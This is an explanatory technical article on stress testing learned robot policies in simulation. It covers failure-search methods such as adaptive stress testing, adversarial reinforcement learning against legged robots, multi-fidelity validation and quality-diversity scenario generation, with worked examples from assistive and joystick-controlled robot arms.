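# Generating difficult environments and human behaviour to stress-test learned robot policies

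## What a stress test of a learned robot policy consists of

Stress testing a robot means searching for situations in which it fails, before it meets them in use. Engineers also call this red teaming. It matters most for robots that learn their behaviour from data, because nobody can tell by inspecting the data where the behaviour will stop working. Most of the testing happens in simulation, where a program varies the objects, the room, the camera images or the movements of a simulated person until the robot fails. The program is also designed to keep these variations realistic.

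*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. In its simulator, a person sits in a chair with a robot arm mounted on it. The person has an itch at one of two places on their own arm, and the robot has to work out which during the run. A run lasts 100 time steps, about 15 seconds, and the robot succeeds if it keeps proper contact with the spot for 25 of them. The team trained a simulated human, froze its behaviour, and then trained a robot policy to help it. With that partner the robot succeeded nearly every time. Then one of the authors took the person's place in virtual reality and tried to make the robot fail. With one of the two policies tested, extending an arm was enough to send the robot into an unstable rotation. This is one expert's remark about one policy, and no physical robot was involved. Still,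 extending an arm is an ordinary movement, and the near-perfect success rate with the simulated human had not revealed the problem.

### Why a policy fails outside its training data

A learned policy is a function, now nearly always a neural network, that maps observations (camera images, joint angles, perhaps a written instruction) to actions. Developers train it to imitate a human operator's demonstrations, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and the training procedure strengthens those that earn reward. Neither procedure does much to determine how the policy will act in situations absent from training. The itch-scratching policy had been trained with only one partner, and an extended arm presumably presented it with postures that its training had not included.

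Unlike an image classifier's outputs, a robot's actions also change what it observes next, so a slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar situation, where the next action is likely to be worse. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, lists these compounding errors among the main obstacles to deployment, along with distribution shift, the mismatch between training data and the world. He adds that even a change that looks negligible can put a policy in situations its training data don't reliably cover.

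Larger models have not removed the problem. The most capable manipulation policies today are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, and changed one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the camera position or the arm's starting pose. Some models that solved about 95% of the original tasks fell below 30% when the camera or the starting pose changed. Newer policies do better but still fail often. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released policies on the original and altered tasks. All six solved between 96.5% and 98.1% of the original tasks, but on average they solved 58% with an altered camera and 60% with an altered starting pose, against 95% under altered lighting. The policy with the best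 original score came fifth of the six once the scenes changed, though its results still await verification. These figures come only from simulation, and with six policies the change in ranking is suggestive at most, but they do show that policies scoring about 97% on familiar tasks can behave very differently when the conditions change slightly.

### The parts of a test

A fixed list of altered scenes is a simple stress test. A full stress test has five parts, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) provides a common notation for them.

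The policy under test is the learned controller, which testers hold fixed throughout. Most methods treat it as a black box, giving it situations and observing what happens. Methods that prove properties of a network from its weights work for small networks but do not scale to millions or billions of parameters.

A scenario is one complete test situation, with its objects, layout, lighting, instruction and the behaviour of any people. The scenario parameters $x$ are the numbers or choices in it that the search may change. They can be a short list (where the mug stands, how bright the lamp is) or a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ with one entry per time step, such as the movements of a simulated human. The choice of parameters limits which failures the test can find. In the itch-scratching test, the search changes only how the person moves, so it cannot find failures caused by a loose sleeve.

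The test then needs a way to run the scenario $x$ and produce a record of what happened, $f(x)$. This is usually a physics simulator, partly for safety and partly because a stress test needs so many runs. He et al. trained 54 simulated humans against one robot policy, each for 576,000 time steps. At 0.15 seconds a step, each training run would take a real person 24 hours, and all 54 would take 54 days, which is too long to ask of a volunteer. The simulations took 648 core-hours on a cluster.

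The test also needs a measure of failure, and the simplest is a condition that a run either meets or breaks. A single blow refutes "the robot never strikes the person's head", but no finite run can refute "the robot eventually scratches the itch", so testers add a deadline to conditions of the second kind. A graded measure is more useful for the search because it distinguishes between runs that all pass. Corso and colleagues define a cost $c(x)$ that drops below a threshold exactly when the run fails. For collisions, a common choice is the closest distance between the robot and the person, which would single out a run in which the gripper passed two centimetres from the face as a place to search further. Graded measures can also mix outcomes of unequal importance. The robot's reward, which He and colleagues use, may be low because the robot hit the person's body or only because its arm hung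 idle too far from the itch, so someone still has to look at the failures.

The last working part is the search method, or adversary, which uses the results so far to choose the next scenario. It may be an optimiser, a planner or a second learned policy that earns reward when the robot does badly.

These five parts are enough to produce failures, and for most policies they produce them easily. A simulated person who can move in any way can throw an elbow into the gripper, and no robot copes with every possible movement. Most of the dispute about stress tests therefore concerns a sixth part, a standard of naturalness, which is a rule for judging how closely a scenario resembles what occurs in reality. For Corso and colleagues, the standard is a probability $p(x)$, which the tester builds from expert knowledge or learns from data. In the work of He and colleagues, it is a second network trained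 to tell the adversary's movements from reference recordings. Either way, the standard is only as good as the reference. The recordings in the itch-scratching study came from the simulated human, so "natural" there means "like the simulated human", as the paper acknowledges. A standard that is too loose fills the results with contorted movements, while one that is too strict keeps the search among the movements on which the robot trained, where it finds no failures.

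### Why random testing is not enough

Instead of using an adversary, a tester can draw scenarios at random, in the proportions in which they occur in use, and count the failures. The count directly estimates how often the policy will fail, but this method takes many runs.

Suppose the policy fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5% for some value of $p$, then $n$ clean runs are good evidence against that value. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

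$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 20 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%, and after 50 it is 5.8%, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Getting the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1% takes 29, 299 and 2,995 such runs respectively, according to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems.

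Showing that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even at that rate, a thousand assistive arms, each used ten times a day, would produce about one failure a day. At five minutes a run, including the time to reset the scene, 30,000 runs occupy one robot for 2,500 hours. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs, and the whole test has to be repeated if the policy is retrained.

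Even these numbers are optimistic, because robot trials are seldom independent. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of 300 clean runs, which would support a 1% bound on the failure rate if they were independent. If they come from 15 sessions of 20 runs each, with a correlation of 0.1 between runs in the same session, they are equivalent to only about 103 independent runs, and the bound rises to nearly 3%. The formula also assumes that the test scenarios come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Thirty thousand clean runs with a partner who always keeps the elbow bent would not test how the policy handles an extended arm.

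Random sampling is especially poor at finding failures that depend on a sequence of events. Suppose the simulated person makes one of two movements at each time step, and the robot fails only after a particular series of twenty. A random test produces that series about once in a million tries. An adversary with a graded measure may need far fewer tries, provided the measure worsens along the way, because it can keep the first few right choices and build on them. However, the adversary's runs are no longer a fair sample, so a 60% failure rate in those runs does not directly give the policy's failure rate in real ones.

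### Three questions a test can answer

What a tester should accept in that trade depends on the question. Corso and colleagues distinguish three.

Falsification tests whether the policy can fail at all by searching for any $x$ such that $f(x)$ breaks the safety condition. The search stops when it finds one. This is useful during development, when developers can learn from any new kind of failure. Finding a failure proves that the policy can fail, but a search that finds none may have been too weak.

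Most-likely failure analysis finds the failure with the highest $p(x)$. Unlike falsification, it needs a model of how often things happen, which lets it rank the extended arm above the flung elbow because the extended arm is more likely.

Failure probability estimation asks how often the policy will fail when scenarios occur as often as they do in deployment. Formally this is the total probability of all the failing scenarios together:

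$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\ \text{breaks the condition}\}\big]$$

This is the number that matters for acceptance and certification. It is also the hardest to get, for the reasons just given, although some methods can correct the results of a directed search to give an estimate.

An answer to one of these questions can mislead when it is used to answer another. Suppose a robot fails whenever the person fully extends an arm, which happens in one session out of 500. Suppose it also fails in each of a thousand unrelated odd situations, each of which occurs once in 100,000 sessions. The extended arm is the most likely failure, at 0.2% of sessions, but the odd situations add up to 1%. A team that finds and fixes the most likely failure has therefore removed a sixth of the failures. Falsification might have found any one of the 1,001 kinds of failure, without showing how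 many others there were.

### Small perturbations and natural variation

Image classification has a standard robustness test that seems as though it should carry over to robots. The tester searches for a change to a photograph's pixels that is too small to see but makes the network give a wrong answer. The size limit serves as a naturalness standard. If a person cannot see the difference, a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so any new answer is a mistake.

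For an assistive robot, the equivalent is to alter the person's movements slightly at each time step. He et al. argue that this can give a misleading picture, because people do not move in arbitrary ways, and a robot might fail under small adversarial changes while coping with large natural ones. With a limit of two degrees per joint, for example, the test allows a pattern of tiny twitches in the shoulder, elbow and wrist, timed to make one particular neural network fail, that nobody will ever produce in practice. ItSexcludes straightening the elbow from a right angle, which people do without thinking, because that moves the joint by ninety degrees. A policy can therefore pass the test and still start to spin when somebody stretches.

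Raising the limit does not help much, because a limit of ninety degrees allows the stretch but also every contortion of the same size. The size of a change in joint angles is a poor guide to what people do. A small change can also grow, because the robot responds to the altered movement and the person, unlike a photograph, responds to the robot. After a hundred steps, the two may be somewhere that neither would have reached otherwise.

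Small perturbations remain the right test where something could really cause them, such as sensor noise or an attacker with access to the camera feed. For human movement, the tester needs a measure of how people move and must decide how far from ordinary movement the search may go. Image researchers usually fix such a limit in advance. He and colleagues see no obvious value for the limit when human movement is what varies, so they run the search at many different settings.

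## Searching for the worst or the likeliest failure

The search works in much the same way however the tester limits the scenarios. A program proposes a batch of scenarios, runs the policy in each one and scores the runs with the function $c(x)$, which is low when the robot does badly. It keeps the lowest-scoring scenarios, proposes new ones near them, and repeats until the robot fails or the budget runs out.

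### The cross-entropy method and CMA-ES

Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next batch. The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution $q(x;\theta)$ over the scenario parameters. This is often a normal distribution, in which case $\theta$ is its mean and spread. Corso and colleagues describe a version in which each round has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ scenarios from $q(x;\theta)$ and run them.
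2. Keep the fraction $\rho$ with the lowest cost, usually between 1% and 20%.
3. Fit $\theta$ to the kept scenarios and draw the next batch from the new distribution.

Suppose that the itch-scratching test varies only how far the person reaches, measured in standard deviations from their usual reach, and that the robot fails beyond 4. If reaches follow a standard normal distribution, random testing produces a failure about once in 32,000 runs. The cross-entropy search runs 100 scenarios and keeps the ten longest reaches, which average about 1.75. It centres the next batch there, with the same spread, and the ten longest reaches now average about 3.5. The robot fails in nearly a third of the runs in the third batch, which is centred on 3.5, so the search finds failures within 300 runs instead of tens of thousands.

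The ten kept reaches, however, have a standard deviation of only about 0.4, so if the program fits the spread as well as the centre, the second batch is much narrower than the first and the third is narrower still. The centres move from 1.75 to 2.5 to 2.8 and stall just below 3, so the search never finds the failure. Programmers usually prevent this by setting a minimum spread or by blending the new spread with the old one.

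A variant, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), avoids the problem by measuring the spread of the kept scenarios from the old centre instead of from their own average. In the example, this gives a spread of about 1.8 instead of 0.4, before the method blends it with earlier values, so the search takes longer steps while it is making progress. CMA-ES also learns how parameters vary together. If the robot fails only when the person reaches both further and faster, new scenarios will tend to raise or lower reach and speed together. Corso and colleagues note that existing falsification tools use CMA-ES without modification.

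So far the search selects scenarios only by damage, so unless it is stopped at the first failure, it will move on to ever longer reaches. The full cross-entropy method corrects this by weighting each kept scenario by $p(x)/q(x;\theta)$, which is how many times more common the scenario is in reality than in the batch. A reach of 4.1 then counts for far more than a reach of 5, and the centre settles at about 4.2, just past the point of failure.

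### Adversaries that act at every time step

Searching over one number is easy, but a simulated person with seven moving joints requires a search over 700 numbers in a run of 100 time steps. The space of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run, which Corso and colleagues consider the biggest drawback of methods that treat a whole run as a single point in the search space.

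Reinforcement learning replaces the list of 700 numbers with an adversary that observes the current state and chooses the next disturbance. A disturbance is anything the adversary may change, such as a push, a sensor error or a person's movement. Because the adversary reacts to what the robot does, it can time a push for the moment when a foot leaves the ground, even if the robot's gait has shifted. It can also handle randomness in the simulator. However, training the adversary may take a great many runs and can be brittle.

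Adaptive stress testing is the best-known way to set up such an adversary. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed it on aircraft collision avoidance, and their reward has three cases:

$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

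Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, which may be zero, and $d$ is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run stayed from failing. The last line makes the adversary search for the most likely failure rather than just any failure. The adversary maximises the sum of its rewards, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. If the disturbances at different steps are independent given the state, that product is the likelihood of the whole sequence. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the failing sequence with the highest total reward is also the most likely one.

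For example, if disturbances are standard normal, the log-likelihood of a disturbance $x$ is $-x^2/2$ minus a constant of about 0.92. Suppose a robot falls in one run after a single push of four standard deviations, and in another run of equal length after two pushes of two standard deviations each, at different steps. The single push lowers the log-likelihood by $4^2/2 = 8$, while the two smaller pushes lower it by $2^2/2 = 2$ each, or 4 together. The constants cancel because the runs are equally long, so the run with two pushes is $e^{8-4} = e^4 \approx 55$ times as likely. A search for any failure does not distinguish between the two runs, but the adaptive stress test scores the likelier one higher.

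If a fall depends only on the sum of independent Gaussian pushes, spreading a total of 4 standard deviations evenly over $n$ steps lowers the log-likelihood by $8/n$ relative to no pushes. Four pushes of one standard deviation therefore lower it by only 2, compared with 8 for a single push of four. The likeliest failure is thus often a series of fairly ordinary events whose effects add up. Lee and colleagues similarly found that near-collisons between their aircraft seldom had a single cause.

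The search can go wrong if the penalty for not causing a failure is too small or if the reward measures likelihood poorly. Leaving the constant aside, an adversary that never disturbs the robot loses nothing for likelihood. If the penalty is only 3 and the likeliest failure lowers the reward by 4, the adversary does best by leaving the robot alone. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) therefore uses a penalty of at least 10,000 when testing a neural network that balances a pole on a cart. In an example with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, the same paper replaces the log-likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single variable is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Unless the tester squares that distance, one push of 4 and two pushes of 2 lower the reward equally, so the reward no longer favours the likelier failure.

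### What adaptive stress testing found in aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances tried so far and directs more runs to the promising branches. A run counted as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

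The team searched from 100 starting situations, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near-collision in 18. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was now below the other and climbed towards it. It is not known whether the other 82 situations could have led to near-collisions that the search missed.

The 18% comes from keeping the best of the adversary's 2,000 attempts at each situation, so it is not a failure probability. In nearly six million random encounters from the same statistical model of air traffic, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of about 0.017%. That rate is about a thousand times lower, but it doesn't contradict the 18% because random encounters don't involve a search for failures.

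Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure is useful partly because it bounds the likelihood of all the others. This holds for each of the others individually, provided the search has found the most likely failure. It doesn't limit their combined likelihood, as the earlier example of a thousand rare failures showed.

Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and rewarded the adversary for making one fail while the other stayed safe. In 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 that occurred only with TCAS. A robotics team could use the same comparison to check whether retraining a policy has introduced new failures.

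Later work replaced the tree search with a neural network. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search did, with less computation.

### Attacks on a walking robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained adversaries against two learned policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was a simple policy that walks without seeing the ground. The other was a much more robust policy that a team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in caves and tunnels.

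Against the simple policy, the adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis while the robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The team first tried four standard tests with random pushes within the same limit. None produced a fall in 1,000 trials, but the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

People did little better than the random tests. The team gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, which also let them alter its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and the fastest took four seconds on average to make it fall. An adversary with the same controls and a reaction rate reduced to a human level averaged 1.38 seconds. Five minutes is short compared with the adversary's training, so the result is better evidence of how hard these failures are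 to find by hand than of the best a person could do.

The competition policy faced three kinds of disturbance. The adversary could:

- alter the walking commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, and the turning command by up to 0.5 radians per second;
- add up to 3 degrees of error to the robot's estimate of its own orientation;
- push on the feet with up to 15 newtons along each axis.

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. No adversary with only one kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two kinds together were enough.

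Shi and colleagues tested the physical robot with only the commands and the orientation errors, because they couldn't reproduce the pushes accurately. On flat ground, the robot stayed up when the errors were limited to 2 degrees but lost its balance when they could reach 3 degrees, and the team stopped that run before it fell. The simulated robot behaved the same way at both limits, which is good evidence that the weakness is in the policy, not the simulator.

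It is less clear how often the failure would happen in use. Motion-capture recordings showed that the robot's real orientation errors came close to 3 degrees even on flat indoor ground, so the size of the errors is plausible. But the attack also needs the commands to change in step with the errors, and the study does not estimate how often a real operator and a real sensor would produce that combination. The adversary loses a point for every step on which the robot stays up, and its reward does not favour likely sequences of errors over unlikely ones within the bounds. The search therefore finds something closer to the worst failure within the bounds than to the most likely one.

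The team then retrained the competition policy in simulation, where each robot had a 5% chance of meeting the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. They warn that a higher probability can make a policy too cautious. The retrained policy followed commands about as accurately as before, with the average speed error changing by less than 0.01 metres per second on four kinds of terrain. It kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original policy had quickly lost it. A newly trained adversary failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees.

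In that last result, the attack may have failed only because the adversary was weak. With the simple policy, for example, the team retrained the policy against an adversary that could push sideways in only one direction. The next adversary could push both ways, and it promptly made the robot fall by pushing in the direction that the retraining had left out.

Several papers from 2025 continued this line of work. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* attacked simulated ANYmal and Aliengo robots, and *Keep on Going* used selective adversarial training to teach humanoid robots more robust motion. Unlike Shi and colleagues' method, the one in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* gives the adversary the negative of the walking policy's reward, so the tester doesn't have to design a separate reward.

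Shi and colleagues had also tried that, and their adversary never made the robot fall. A walking policy earns reward for many things, such as following the commanded speed and using little torque. A fall ends the run and all further penalties, so the adversary did better by keeping the robot upright and making it walk badly. In the 2025 paper, the walking reward consists mainly of forward speed, so a successful attack may slow the robot without making it fall. Comparing attack results therefore requires checking whether the adversary was rewarded for slowing the robot or for making it fall.

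### Weak signals and dead ends

An adversary learns little from a pass-or-fail result alone, so Shi and colleagues also rewarded theirs for tilting the robot, shaking it and overloading its motors. Training converged after 240 iterations with all of these rewards, 650 without those for tilting and shaking, and 720 without the one for overloading the motors. The robot still fell in both of the slower cases.

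Graded measures can also mislead the search. Suppose a tester scores the assistive arm by how close the gripper comes to the person's face. The search may settle on making the person lean forward, which reliably brings the gripper within five centimetres but never causes contact. The dangerous spin begins only when the person extends an arm, which at first moves the face further away. Every small step from the lean towards the extended arm makes the score worse, so the search stays at the lean, a local optimum. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive stress testing is susceptible to this problem.

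Restarting from different places helps, as does simulated annealing, an older method that sometimes accepts a worse scenario. It accepts a scenario whose cost is higher by $\Delta c$ with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta c}$, where $\beta$ controls how tolerant the search is. Neither method guarantees that the search will find the extended arm, and both need more runs.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

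An adversary gets the same reward for exposing a flaw in the simulator as for exposing a flaw in the robot. If the physics engine lets a gripper pass through a sleeve, or computes an impossible force when two surfaces touch at a sharp angle, a thorough search will probably find and exploit the error.

Leaving something out of a simulator can also make failures look more likely than they are. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found began when a pilot in level flight suddenly swerved towards another aircraft. Real collision avoidance systems warn pilots about nearby traffic well before telling them to climb or descend, which makes such blunders rarer. The simulator had no such warnings, so it overestimated how likely these failures were.

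The likelihood model can be wrong in subtler ways. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent, which makes a push of +2 followed by one of −2 exactly as likely as two pushes of +2. Many real disturbances change more slowly. If neighbouring steps had a correlation of 0.9, the log-likelihood would be about −2.1 for two pushes of +2 and −40 for the reversal. Without a correction, the adversaries of Shi and colleagues jumped between extremes, so the team added a penalty that favours smooth changes. Smoothness alone doesn't make a movement human, so human movement needs a much richer standard of naturalness.

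The best check is to repeat the failure outside the simulator that produced it, as Shi and colleagues did on the physical robot. If that would endanger a person, a second, more detailed simulator can at least rule out the first one's cruder errors.

### Using cheap and expensive simulators together

The basic idea of multi-fidelity validation is to search for failures in a fast, rough simulator, then repeat the worst runs in a slower, more detailed one. "Fidelity" means how closely a simulator matches reality. If each run in the detailed simulator takes a minute, 2,000 runs from each of 100 starting situations take nearly five months on one machine. If the rough simulator takes a second per run, the same search takes about 56 hours, and repeating the ten worst runs from each starting situation in the detailed simulator adds another 17.

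Some failures found in the rough simulator are only near-failures in the detailed one, but discarding them loses useful information from the search. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) uses them as starting points. It trains the adversary in the detailed simulator with the backward algorithm, which starts near the end of a known failure, where only a few more disturbances are needed, and then moves the starting point back in stages. Starting close to a failure also eases the problem of weak signals.

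In that scheme, information flows only from the rough simulator to the detailed one. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, let it flow both ways. Their program counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It starts in the least detailed simulator and moves to a more detailed one after it has been through enough familiar situations. When it reaches unfamiliar ones, it returns to a less detailed simulator to explore them with less computation. What it learns in a more detailed simulator replaces the estimates from the rougher ones. At the end, it checks every failure in the most detailed simulator and discards those that are not plausible there.

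Beard and Baheri tested the method on a four-by-four grid, where the adversary tries to intercept or block another agent and the low-fidelity simulator models the effect of puddles incorrectly. This is much simpler than a robot arm with cameras and soft contact, so the study supports the idea more than it shows how much time the method would save in practice. The final check removes failures that occur only in the low-fidelity simulator, but it cannot recover failures that never occurred there. If that simulator treats clothing as part of the body, a search that relies on it will probably miss a sleeve caught in the gripper.

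### Finding the same failure again

A search that works well tends to find the same failure every time. In adaptive stress testing, this happens because, once the adversary has found a failure, the reward only encourages it to make that failure more likely. Shi and colleagues also found that each training run settled on one attack. They obtained three kinds of failure by changing the weights in the reward (a fall, the robot's body hitting its own front leg, and an overloaded knee motor), but this approach requires the tester to think of each kind in advance.

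Beard and Baheri automate part of this. When the search has settled on a failure, their program finds the step at which the best action beats the second best by the widest margin and lowers the reward there, so that the search gradually stops being rewarded for that failure. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) aims for variety from the start and collects terrains on which simulated two-legged and four-legged robots fail in different ways.

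## Searching for many different failures

A designer could often have guessed the worst scenario. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) tests a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. The worst user is one who always pushes the joystick the wrong way. An adversary finds that user easily, but real users seldom behave like that, and the result gives the designer nothing to fix. The designer would learn more from knowing how unsteady the person's hand can be before the robot goes to the wrong object, or how close together two objects can stand before the robot confuses them. To answer such questions, a tester needs failures from many different combinations of users and layouts.

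### How quality diversity search works

Quality diversity search keeps the most damaging scenario found for each combination of features the tester chose. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes the general form, which has an objective $f(x)$ and one or more measures $m(x)$. The objective is high when the robot does badly (the reverse of the cost $c(x)$ used so far), and the measures describe the scenario without rating the robot's performance. For the joystick robot, $f$ could be the time taken to reach the right object, and the measures could be the distance between the objects and the unsteadiness of the user's hand.

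The program divides the range of each measure into intervals, which produces a grid of cells called the archive. Each cell stores one scenario, the one with the highest $f$ found there so far. The search tries to maximise the QD-score, which is the sum over all $M$ cells:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the scenario stored in cell $i$, and an empty cell counts as zero. The score therefore rises when the search fills a new cell or finds a worse failure for a cell it has already filled.

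Random sampling fills an archive poorly. In the joystick study, five numbers between −5 and 5 centimetres describe how far the user's path strays sideways. Unsteadiness is measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, which ranges from 0 to about 11 centimetres. If a program draws the five numbers uniformly, the result is usually between 5 and 8 centimetres. It falls below 1 centimetre only about once in 19,000 draws, because all five numbers have to be small at once. A random test of 10,000 scenarios would probably include no user that steady.

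MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), gets around this by building on the scenarios it has already stored. It starts with a batch of random scenarios and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored scenario at random.
2. Add a little Gaussian noise to its parameters.
3. Run the new scenario and compute $f$ and the measures.
4. Store it if its cell is empty or if its $f$ is higher than that of the scenario already there.

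Once the archive contains a user with a fairly steady hand, some variations on that user will be even steadier and fill the neighbouring cells. The archive also helps the search get past local optima, such as the forward lean that kept the earlier search from reaching the extended arm. If arm extension were one of the measures, the half-extended arm would have its own cell. The search would keep it despite its lower score and could reach the fully extended arm from there.

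MAP-Elites adds noise equally in every direction, which wastes runs if most directions lead nowhere new. Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, therefore combined it with CMA-ES, which learns from each batch where to look next. In the combined method, CMA-ME, the search ranks scenarios by how much they improve the archive instead of by how much damage they do:

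$$\Delta = f(x') - f(x_{\text{old}})$$

Here $x'$ is the new scenario and $x_{\text{old}}$ is the one already in its cell. If the cell is empty, the second term is zero.

Suppose an archive has four cells, three holding scenarios worth 10, 8 and 5 and one empty. The QD-score is 23. Filling the empty cell with a scenario worth 9 raises the score to 32, while replacing the 10 with a scenario worth 11 adds only 1. CMA-ES on its own would rank the 11 first, but CMA-ME ranks the 9 first and moves the next batch towards it.

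The 2019 version favours new cells even more strongly by ranking every scenario that fills an empty cell above every scenario that improves an occupied one. A scenario worth 2 in the empty cell would rank above one that raised the last cell from 5 to 10, even though the first adds less to the score. If no scenario in a batch fills or improves a cell, the search restarts from a randomly chosen stored scenario.

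CMA-ME can leave a promising region too soon. Suppose the search finds five scenarios in a row that are worth 100 and all belong in the same empty cell. The first improves the archive by 100 and the other four by nothing, so the search moves away, even though a little more effort there might have found something worse. A later method, CMA-MAE, compares each new scenario with a threshold $t$ that rises more slowly than the best score in the cell. As Nikolaidis describes it, each new scenario updates the threshold by

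$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f(x')$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a threshold that starts at zero, the same five scenarios count as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search moves on gradually. This also helps when many failures have the same score, as happens when runs reach their time limit. Once CMA-ME has filled the nearby cells with such runs, it can no longer use the scores to choose a direction. In CMA-MAE, less-visited cells still have lower thresholds, so the search moves towards them.

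### A robot that stops at the wrong bottle

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used MAP-Elites to test a published controller for the joystick arm. The controller is a hand-designed planner that assigns a probability to each object the person might want, updates these probabilities as the joystick moves, and steers towards the more likely objects. The search treats the planner as a black box, so it would work the same way on a learned policy such as a neural network.

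In the main experiment, each scenario consisted of the positions of two bottles within an area of 25 by 20 centimetres and the five sideways deviations in the user's path. The simulated user steered towards each point on that path in turn, pushing more gently as the gripper neared it. A run ended when the gripper reached the correct bottle or after ten seconds, and $f$ was the time taken.

Each search ran 10,000 scenarios. With the distance between the bottles and the user's unsteadiness as measures, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the archive on average, compared with 48% for random sampling and 39% for CMA-ES. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives about 7.6 seconds per cell for CMA-ES and 7.1 for MAP-Elites, so CMA-ES found slightly worse scenarios on average, but in a much smaller part of the archive. When the second measure was instead how rational the user's movements looked,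 MAP-Elites still filled 63% of the cells, while the other two filled less than 25%.

Many of the failures were unsurprising. When the bottles stood close together and the user's hand was unsteady, the robot often went to the wrong one. But when one bottle stood directly behind the other, the robot failed even with a user whose aim was almost perfect. On its way to the far bottle, the gripper came close to the near one and stopped there.

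The failure comes from how the robot infers the person's goal. It assumes that people move to reduce the cost of reaching what they want. In this controller, that cost is constant until the gripper comes within a certain distance of a bottle, then falls steadily as it gets closer. As the gripper passes the near bottle, the cost for that bottle drops well below the cost for the far one, so the robot becomes almost certain that the person wants the near one. The person's command still points towards the far bottle, but the robot adds its own command towards the near one. Because the simulated user pushes gently near each point on the path, the two commands can cancel out, and the arm stops. When the researchers removed the falling part of the cost, the robot reached the right bottle both in this scenario and in one with an unsteady user.

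This failure is partly due to the simulated user. A real person would probably push the joystick harder when the robot arm stopped, and the researchers confirmed that a full push frees it. They conclude that a real user could always reach the bottle eventually, but would have to fight the robot to get there. They also reproduced some of the scenarios on a physical arm with real joystick input.

The same search can compare two controllers. In a scene with an obstacle, the researchers tested a second controller, which averages the person's command with the robot's own. It sometimes hit the obstacle even with a nearly perfect user. If the person steers to the left of the obstacle and the robot to the right, each path is safe, but their average can lead straight into it. Earlier theoretical work had predicted this problem, and the first controller avoided it.

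### Replacing most of the simulation with predictions

A joystick run lasts at most ten seconds, but simulating one run of a longer task can take a couple of minutes. At two minutes each, 10,000 runs would take one processor two weeks. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of simulations needed by training a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts the result of a run from the scenario parameters.

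They tested it on the joystick task and on a longer one in which a person sticks a label on each of three packages and a robot arm stamps each one. The two cannot work on the same package at once, so the robot guesses which package the person is reaching for and goes to a different one. Here $f$ is the time the pair takes to finish, up to a limit of 100 seconds.

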